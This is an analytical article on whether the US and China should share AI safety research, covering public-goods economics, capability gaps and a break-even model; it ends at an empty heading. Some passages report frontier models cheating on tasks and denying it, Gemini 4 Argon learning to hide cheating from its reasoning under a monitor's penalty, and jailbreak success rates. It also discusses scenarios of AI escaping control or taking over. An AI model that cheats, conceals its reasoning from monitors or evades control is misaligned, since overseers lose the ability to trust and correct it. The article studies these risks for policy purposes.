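# Sharing AI alignment and safety research between rival states

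## Safety knowledge and the ways it reaches a rival

Sharing AI safety research between rival states means letting a rival have the papers, tools, test results and working experience that make AI systems less dangerous. The main case is the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. People who favour sharing argue that an unsafe system built in one country can harm everyone, so each country benefits when the other takes precautions. Opponents answer that sharing safety research also helps a rival improve its AI more generally, because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, for military as well as civilian purposes.

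Many people support both restricting China's access to AI and cooperating with it on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, restrict access to their products in China and describe the American lead as a matter of national security. Both have also called for cooperation with China on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that asked Washington to keep its limits on selling advanced chips to China but conceded that slowing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In response, China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. A day later Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing.

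Alignment, the narrower of the two terms in this dispute, is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks and watched for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. This was a failure of alignment rather than skill, because the models tried to pass by means that the people setting the tasks did not want.

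Safety research is broader than alignment research. It includes any work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including alignment, testing, monitoring and safeguards against misuse. For example, measuring how well a model can break into a computer network is safety research, but it has little to do with whether the model obeys. A perfectly obedient model is still dangerous when a criminal uses it. This matters a good deal between rivals, because an obedient model follows the instructions of whoever runs it.

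### What there is to share

"Safety knowledge" lumps together at least five different things, and a government could sensibly treat each one differently.

Published methods are the most familiar kind of safety knowledge. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Anyone who reads the papers can try it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this method as an example of a capability externality, a gain in AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety research.

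With a software tool, the recipient doesn't have to rebuild a method from its description. The UK institute built Inspect, a framework for running tests on AI models. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers another, Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Bucknall and colleagues note that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, used both in a pilot testing exercise.

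A reader can learn from test results what a model does, but not how to build one. The cheating finding is a test result, and so is a statement that one country's models are some months behind another's at hacking. In 2026 the American government was publishing less of what it knew about testing, even though results seem easy to share. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August and had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Such secrecy keeps the document from Chinese developers, but also from British testers and American universities.

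Warnings about dangerous capabilities are another kind of safety knowledge. They provide evidence that a model can give serious help with, say, cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can evade human oversight. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) is an example. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Lee found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The finding gives browser makers a reason to close the interval, but attackers can also use it to estimate what an attack would cost. The example also runs against the usual picture of how safety knowledge moves between rivals, because the US research group Epoch AI published a finding about a Chinese model that its Chinese developer could use.

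The last kind is tacit know-how, practical knowledge that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help make a pathogen. It may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions and the wrong tools. Experienced testers develop a feel for which explanation is right, and others learn this by working with them rather than by reading their papers.

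### The channels

Open publication is the widest channel and the hardest to control. Anyone can read a public paper, so a rival gets it on the same day as an ally. Open-source code spreads the same way, but users can also inspect it, modify it and send improvements back. Neither channel requires two governments to agree on anything, or even to talk to each other.

Exchange between companies is narrower but transfers more. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a lab Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the lab under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the whole field, including American companies. That research was on AI in general rather than safety, but the example shows that this kind of arrangement can transfer trained people as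 well as results, and in both directions.

Expert dialogue brings together researchers who do not formally represent their governments, an arrangement diplomats call track two. At a meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series, Western and Chinese academics chose verification as a subject for joint work. Verification means ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Participants at these meetings mostly share judgements about which problems matter and build some trust, since code and test data can usually be shared without meeting.

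Government agreement is the most visible channel but so far the least substantial. American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI governance was due to come up again at a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump planned for September 2026 in Washington. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described a great deal of cooperation between academics, some between companies, and much less between the governments.

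How well a channel works depends on which of the five kinds of knowledge it carries. A paper can convey a method, but tacit know-how tends to require a shared laboratory or a long visit. A warning may be too dangerous to publish in full and too urgent to hold until the next summit, so two states that barely talk may have no obvious way to share it.

### Working in parallel and working together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration, which helps in sorting proposals. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree to pursue common goals, and then each acts on its own, while collaboration means that they pursue the goals jointly. Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" for both, and admit that scholars define these terms differently.

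Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intention to guide AI towards good uses, without having to show each other anything. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise in which government staff from the American and British institutes worked on the same task. The 2024 nuclear agreement counts as coordination by the same definitions, since each side keeps humans in charge of its own arsenal.

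When states collaborate, each has to let the other see something of how its people work, which is how tacit know-how spreads. National security objections therefore apply much more strongly to joint work than to coordination through parallel promises, which lets each state keep its methods to itself.

Much sharing is one-sided, with no joint project or exchange. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues class this as cooperation in which the leader in a technology shares it out of self-interest, although the designs went only one way. They add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Publishing a safety paper that a rival then reads is much more like this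 than like running a joint laboratory, but people arguing about "cooperating with China" often don't distinguish the two.

### The actors

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their strongest models but keep the trained parameters private. The Chinese developers most relevant here are Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (which makes GLM) and DeepSeek. All three release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They work under American-led restrictions that bar China from the most advanced AI chips.

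The US government's AI testing body, part of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI systems. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since the autumn of 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is in a poor position to share anything. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI has no permanent leader, receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, which Congress began asking about in August. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Some critics fear that findings could now be softened to suit the industry.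 Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget. The UK founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests leading models, including Chinese ones, and continues to publish. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training.

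China has no single body of the same type. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 to represent the country in international discussions of AI safety, but it is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked think tanks. A foreign institute that wants a Chinese counterpart to test models with may not know whom to contact. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, promotes safety work among Chinese developers, reports on Chinese safety research in English and helps bring Chinese and foreign experts together.

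### How far behind Chinese models are

What a rival gains from shared research depends partly on how much it already has. Analysts usually estimate this by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so the date of the measurement matters. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts China well ahead in open-weight models.

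Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Using its own general index, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap is larger for hacking ability. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The analysis predates Moonshot's release of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK's AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, had earlier put the cyber gap at four to seven months for slightly older models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

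| Who measured | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

Public tests may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison covering 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. All these figures also leave out unreleased models. As Raschka points out, both Chinese and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

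So the lead is probably three to seven months, perhaps more on tests that nobody can prepare for. A lead that short can be used to argue both for and against sharing safety research. If it is three months, an American official has reason to worry about any shared method that happens to speed up Chinese development by one month. But secrecy can then protect only a short head start, and anyone can already download a Chinese model that turns browser fixes into attacks, with whatever safeguards its developer knew how to build. These tests measure capability, not the quality of those safeguards. A developer three months behind in capability could be much further behind in safety, or not behind at all.

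## Safety knowledge as a global public good

The simplest economic argument for sharing safety research is that researchers keep what they know when they share it. If a laboratory in Beijing learns from an American paper how to test a model, the American researchers can still use the test, and they also benefit if it prevents an accident that would have crossed borders. Proponents of this argument often call AI safety a global public good, meaning that its benefits cross borders, that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using it.

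Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if its holder can keep people from using it. Oil in a reservoir is both, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish are rival, but no one can keep everyone else out of the sea, so they are a common good. A satellite network can serve another subscriber at almost no cost, but its operator can cut off anyone who doesn't pay, so it is a club good. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as global examples.

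### Which safety knowledge qualifies

Safety knowledge doesn't all fall in one box.

| Kind of knowledge | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | No | Public |
| Open-source testing tool | No | No | Public |
| Published test result | No | No | Public |
| Private test suite | No, unless someone trains on it | Yes | Club |
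| Warning passed on in confidence | No | Yes | Club |
| Time of experienced staff | Yes | Yes | Private |

A private test suite is a set of questions that a developer or institute keeps secret. It is non-rival because two laboratories can run the same questions without using them up, but it is excludable because its owner can refuse to share it. However, a recipient who trains a model on the questions spoils them for everyone. Staff time is the clearest example of a resource that is both rival and excludable. An experienced tester who spends a week in Shanghai can't spend that week in London, and her employer decides where she goes. Tacit know-how spreads mostly through staff working in person, so it is much less of a public good than the papers are.

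The table also shows a weakness in the argument. A new alignment method is a club good while it stays on a company's own servers, and it becomes a public good when the company publishes it. We therefore can't decide whether the company should publish the method by calling it a public good. According to the theory, though, keeping others from using an existing method saves nothing, so any case for secrecy has to rest on what they might do with it.

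### Why developers produce too little of it

Suppose a safety method would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million by preventing accidents. Together they would save $20 million, so the work is worth doing, but no single developer will pay $10 million to save $4 million. Each would prefer to wait for another to do it, which economists call free riding. Blomquist and colleagues, who draw on the economists Paul Samuelson and Mancur Olson, expect the same in AI because a company pays the full cost of its safety work and captures only part of the benefit.

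Olson also described an exception, which he called a "privileged" group, where one member gains more than the whole cost of the good and so will pay for it whatever the others do. In the example, one developer large enough to save $12 million would fund the method alone, and the other four would get it free. Leading AI companies likewise do a lot of alignment research because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product. Free riding should therefore be the biggest problem for safety work that doesn't increase sales, such as checking whether a model could help make a pathogen. Much of that work would also do little to help a rival build better AI.

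### How contributions add up

Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. Some depend on the total effort. Cutting ozone-depleting gases, for example, took broad participation by the countries that made them and those that used them. Other goods depend only on the best single effort, because one breakthrough serves everyone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification may be like this. Disease control is closer to a weakest-link good, whose level depends on whoever contributes least, because an outbreak that one country fails to notice can reach all the others.

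Knowledge of how to prevent AI accidents is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to discover a better method for everybody. Safety from accidents, however, depends on what every developer does, and mostly on what the most careless one does.

A careful AI developer can gain more protection from a safety improvement at a careless rival than from the same proportional improvement of its own. If the two developers have independent chances of causing a disaster, 1% for the careful one and 10% for the careless one, the chance of at least one disaster is 10.9% (1 − 0.99 × 0.90). Halving the careful developer's risk lowers this to 10.45%, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 5.95%, a reduction 11 times as large.

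The careful developer's effort still reduces the joint risk a little, so this isn't a pure weakest-link good. Careful developers' combined effort matters more as their number grows. If ten of them each carry a 1% risk and one careless developer carries a 10% risk, the joint risk is 18.6%. Halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 14.1%, and halving the risk of all ten careful ones lowers it to 14.4%. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest when there are few frontier developers, as there are now, and they differ greatly in care. Whether the Chinese developers are more careless than the American ones is a factual question, and the arithmetic would be the same if the reverse were true.

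The argument also assumes that developers' systems fail independently. If developers adopt the same method and it has a hidden flaw, their systems may fail together. That could leave nobody with a working system to fall back on, though it doesn't make a first disaster more likely.

### The Venice statement

The best-known use of the phrase "global public good" for AI safety is in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which participants signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Venice in September 2024. They asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from the competition over AI capabilities.

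The organisers' site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), lists 33 signatories. The Chinese names include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan of Tsinghua University; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Western names include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have also won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. People from competing frontier developers therefore signed the same text, though it does not commit either company or either government to anything.

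The statement then makes three proposals. National safety authorities would register powerful models, report incidents to each other and plan for emergencies. Developers would have to present a strong argument that a highly capable model is safe before deploying it. Governments and philanthropists would fund research on safety and verification, with this funding eventually equal to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. The third proposal is the closest to standard public-goods policy, which usually addresses free riding by sharing the cost.

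The signatories argue that loss of control over an advanced system could harm everyone, so everyone benefits from avoiding it. This is a good argument for treating the absence of AI disasters as a public good, but it doesn't show that every piece of safety research is one, or that a state should share all of it with a rival. The statement's call for privacy-preserving ways of checking claims suggests that the signatories expected states to keep some secrets.

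### Lessons from climate, nuclear safety and health

Blomquist and colleagues published the fullest examination of the idea in March 2025. The 16 co-authors, who do not all agree with every point, include researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Their conceptual paper compares AI with older global problems and sorts existing statements by what each treats as the public good. In the Venice statement, the good is mainly technical safety measures. In the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists issued the same month as the Venice statement, it is scientific understanding. In a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024, it is the ability to govern AI.

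The climate comparison mostly shows why countries may not cooperate. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit, so it is tempted to let others go first. Poorer countries also feared that emissions limits would hold back their industry, so the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues expect similar resistance to AI safety rules from countries that have no frontier developers and want to catch up. They add that strict rules in one place could drive developers to another.

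Nuclear safety is a more hopeful case, in which domestic rules came first. The accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania led to reforms in the United States that later contributed to international standards. The paper gives similar histories for aviation and food. On this reading, a government can start with its own developers without waiting for a treaty. But in the Three Mile Island and food contamination cases, better rules came after something had gone wrong, and the paper warns that fixing AI systems after deployment will probably be much harder than making them safe beforehand.

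In global health, disease surveillance is only as strong as its weakest link, and medical knowledge gains value as more people contribute to it. The COVID-19 pandemic also showed the limits of shared knowledge. All countries could use the same findings about how the virus spread, but vaccine doses and medical supplies were rival goods, and poorer countries went short.

The paper acknowledges problems with treating AI safety as a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies may also invest less in safety research if they have to give away the results. The largest difficulty is capability externalities, which the paper discusses as the "safety-capability paradox". It describes monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as fairly easy to separate from capabilities,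 and technical alignment research as much harder. It also predicts that some developers will present capability work as safety work. Its suggestions, which include trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure, fit a club good better than a public one.

### What Google gave away

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is an imperfect guide, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests, but it helps. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

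*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. This is dangerous because a model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The model mostly learned to keep quiet about its cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which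 suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Another developer can use this result without repeating the experiment. It can check whether its own scoring process sees the model's reasoning and, if so, hide it. It will also know that a drop in confessions is no evidence of better behaviour, so it has to inspect the solutions themselves. Google had already paid for the run and loses nothing when Moonshot or DeepSeek reads about it. Google may even gain, because a rival can more easily catch its own model cheating if the model still reveals it.

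The evidence is modest because it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Naru News notes that OpenAI reported a similar effect in 2025, so Google mainly confirmed a known danger. There are signs that such publications change what others do. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their safety team at Google DeepMind moved the field's views on written reasoning, though this is the team's own impression.

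### Free knowledge and costly precautions

Google's accident also illustrates the main objection, which is that applying safety knowledge takes engineers' time, a private good. Nobody at Google meant to penalize the reasoning, and reading a paper doesn't prevent this kind of slip. Engineers have to check the setup of each training run.

Other precautions cost money every time someone uses the model. For example, a second AI model can read every request to catch those seeking help with hacking, but this takes computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a cheaper method that relies partly on probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Google has put such probes into use. Published research can therefore make a precaution cheaper for everyone, though rarely free.

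A developer may have safety knowledge and still not act on it, because it would bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the world $20 billion, of which $2 billion would fall on the developer. The precaution is worth $200 million to the world but only $20 million to the developer, which will skip it even if the instructions are free. If $8 billion of the damage would fall on the developer's own country, the precaution is worth $80 million to its government, which then has a selfish reason to require it. Sharing safety knowledge should therefore do more good where governments require developers to use it.

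In the earlier example, the careless developer may run a 10% risk because it doesn't know how to do better, in which case a free method could halve that risk. If it is skipping precautions to save time, it may not use the method, as sometimes happens with freely available safety tools. The careful developer doesn't need to be sure which explanation is right, because halving the careless developer's risk is worth 11 times as much to it as halving its own. Sharing a method is therefore better than making an improvement to its own safety that takes the same resources, as long as the chance that the careless developer adopts the method is above one in 11, or about 9%.

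That calculation leaves out any harm from sharing. A method can be non-rival in use and still harm the state that shares it, because states care about relative advantage as well as accidents, and a more reliable model may serve a rival's army. The recipient might also take more risks because it feels safer. With a 20% chance of adoption, sharing in the two-developer example lowers the expected chance of disaster by about one percentage point. If the shared method adds more than one point of risk in other ways, sharing does more harm than good. Public-goods theory explains why a careful developer should care about a careless one and which quantities to compare, but the case for sharing any particular method depends on the chance of adoption and the size of the added risk, which cannot be derived from the theory.

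## Is a rival's controllable AI better than its uncontrollable AI?

Public-goods theory explains why the United States might want Chinese developers to have fewer accidents. But many methods prevent accidents by making AI obey its operator, which also makes it more useful to the Chinese government. Sharing these methods therefore makes sense only if a rival's controllable AI is less dangerous than its uncontrollable AI. An AI is controllable here if it reliably does what its operator wants and the operator can correct or stop it, whatever the operator's aims.

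In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divide the threats AI poses to national security into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Helping a rival control its AI affects each threat differently. When people lose control of a powerful system, it pursues goals nobody chose, which could hurt every country. A government that wants to use AI against others needs a system that obeys. Misuse by rogue actors, such as criminals who want help hacking a hospital, depends mostly on whether a model refuses to help them.

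Third-party misuse is the easiest of the three to deal with. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, cites American government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from 2025. It gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used standard tricks for getting around safeguards, against 8% for comparable American systems. Better safeguards would protect people in both countries and add little to the power of the Chinese government, which can run a model without them. They help less with open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?*. The harder disagreement is about methods that make a model obey its own operator.

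### The case for yes

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that "no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). They conclude that every state has an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links. They add that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race.

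Other states can deter a government that controls its AI, because that government could lose its cities, economy and hold on power. They can also bargain with it, because it can order its systems to keep to a deal. If a system escapes, its makers can't promise anything on its behalf, and threatening them wouldn't change what it does. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that anyone could switch off a superintelligent system, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They think people could stop it only before it became that capable. If so, the care its developer takes matters more than anything other states do afterwards.

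The harm would also cross borders. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, write that the United States and China "share an interest in the continued survival of the human race". They think the two countries' interests diverge over less extreme outcomes, where the question is who gains more power. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar argument about smaller disasters in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that a cyber incident caused by AI could spread through third countries and shared software, so both governments want to contain it early, even if neither trusts the other. Their examples of AI systems evading constraints come from OpenAI, so China has reason to worry about American accidents too.

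### The case for no

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can increase one danger as it reduces another, because a dictator can't rely on a system that ignores orders. Misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work, may take over. If AGI is aligned, its operators may use it to dominate everyone else. They quote the philosopher Simon Friederich, who thinks a group with a near-monopoly of aligned AGI may have "power that is far superior to that provided by any technology today". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also co-wrote the paper with Rendall that favours spreading alignment solutions. The two positions are compatible only if alignment removes a greater danger than it adds.

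Some American advocates think alignment is necessary to win the AI race. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) warns that America can't truly win until its AI loyally pursues American goals. By the same reasoning, an American who shares a solution to alignment with China gives China something it needs to win.

According to Lawfare, some people think the winner of such a race might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance" and that coming second could mean annihilation. Others worry more about repression. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". It also warned that China would use AI to expand its surveillance and repression if it were near parity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

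A rival's partly controllable AI may be more dangerous than one that is either fully controllable or uncontrollable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) predicts that more controllable AI will be used in military and other critical roles. A system that is "marginally safer but still unreliable" could then start a crisis, while no general would have used a plainly unreliable one. This objection to sharing safety research is narrower than the fear of Chinese dominance, and it applies even if China gains no lead.

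### Fear of losing control

If Chinese leaders hold back powerful AI because they doubt they could control it, American help with controlling it would remove one of their reasons for caution. Victor Shih, an expert on the Chinese political system, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the Communist Party fears someone will use AI to usurp its power. For the Party, he said, "developing the brakes is just as important as developing the AI itself". He expects it to place people in agencies and companies who can stop a system, and he is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has a team that can shut down its AI.

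*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a June 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, builds on Shih's account by suggesting that the Party's preoccupation with power, however deplorable, might make it quicker than Washington to stop a rogue AI. The essay also points out that China has refused Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States lifted its ban on them, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. These choices show that Beijing will slow AI for other goals, such as chip independence and employment, but not that it fears losing control of AI.

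Shih's own account also gives reasons to doubt that fear holds China back much. He called the Chinese reaction to DeepSeek's success "very enthusiastic" and expects the Party to invest heavily in AI. His example of what would make a company shut down its AI is a flood of content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, that censors couldn't contain. A company that can shut down a chatbot may not be able to stop a system that copies itself elsewhere. The LessWrong essay cites Chernobyl as a precedent, since officials in an authoritarian state may hide a fault rather than report it.

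The evidence for restraint is therefore one expert's judgement and a few policies that have other explanations. It better supports the conclusion that Chinese leaders want to control their AI and would use methods that help them do so. Their willingness to use these methods makes sharing more effective at preventing accidents and more useful to the Party.

### A break-even condition

A simple inequality puts both dangers on the same scale. Sharing pays if

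(u − a)H > gD

Here u is the chance of a catastrophic loss of control if the rival gets no help, a is that chance if the rival gets help, and H is the harm such a catastrophe would do. The variable g is the added chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage because of the help, and D is the harm that advantage would do. H and D can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

Suppose sharing safety research with China lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm. Sharing then prevents 4 units of expected harm. Suppose it also raises the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage, which counts as 40 units of harm, by g percentage points. If g is 5, sharing adds 2 units of expected harm, so the United States should share. If g is 12, it adds 4.8 units, so the United States should withhold the research. At g = 10, the added harm equals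 the harm prevented.

The inequality also shows how sharing could increase risk by reducing the fear of losing control. Suppose China, without help, would be frightened enough to shelve half its dangerous projects, so that u is 5% rather than 10%. With help, it goes ahead with all of them at the lower risk, and a is still 6%. Sharing then raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and would be a mistake even if a Chinese advantage did no harm. Whether people respond to safer technology in this way is an empirical question.

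### The disputed inputs

Nobody has measured any of the five quantities in the inequality, and people who disagree about sharing often disagree about different ones.

**The chance of catastrophe.** Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40 percent of whom thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is an opinion about the future, and an AI that seeks power may not get it. The case for sharing also depends on how much help would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Shared research can help with training and inspection, but it can't make a developer hold back a model.

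Some writers question whether a lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. In response to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks "How does a marginal advantage on a frontier model become military domination?" He points out that factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the assumption that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack.

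China is also some months behind, so one shared method would have to help it catch up and then pull decisively ahead. An added chance of 12% seems high for a single paper, but more plausible for a large package of methods that made unreliable military systems usable.

Part of g comes from preventing catastrophes. If help turns a Chinese loss of control into Chinese control in four of every hundred futures, at most those four end in Chinese dominance. At D = 40, that does 1.6 units of harm, well below the 4 units prevented. As long as dominance is less harmful than catastrophe, preventing loss of control can't by itself make sharing a mistake. For g to reach 10%, the other 6 points must come from elsewhere, for example from faster Chinese progress or from making systems work that would otherwise have been useless rather than catastrophic.

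The probabilities of a decisive lead and of losing control also tend to rise together. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. An official who fears a decisive Chinese lead should therefore also assume a high risk of catastrophe. If u is 25% and help lowers it to 15%, sharing avoids a loss of 10 units, which outweighs the 4.8-unit loss that made withholding better before.

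The deepest disagreement may be over how bad Chinese dominance would be. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" with total surveillance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If losing to China is as bad as a catastrophe (D = 100), the break-even value of g falls from 10% to 4%.

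Tom Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than one by a person or small group, because people willing to seize the world are often cruel or vengeful, while developers train AI to be kind. He admits that future training may reward productivity more than kindness, and that an AI takeover would itself be a sign that alignment had failed. When the piece was discussed on LessWrong, a commenter recalled that several people there had considered the question and reached the opposite view. Davidson's argument covers any human takeover, including an American one.

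*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, directly makes the comparison with China. It tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare under Chinese rule, but argues that the world would miss far greater gains from moral progress and open debate. D is therefore modest if the standard is a decent life for most people, but enormous if it is the best possible future. The comparison also depends on who would lead instead. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, asks why people assume an American AGI would be better. Someone who fears an American monopoly almost as much as a Chinese one should use a small D.

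### Would China solve control anyway?

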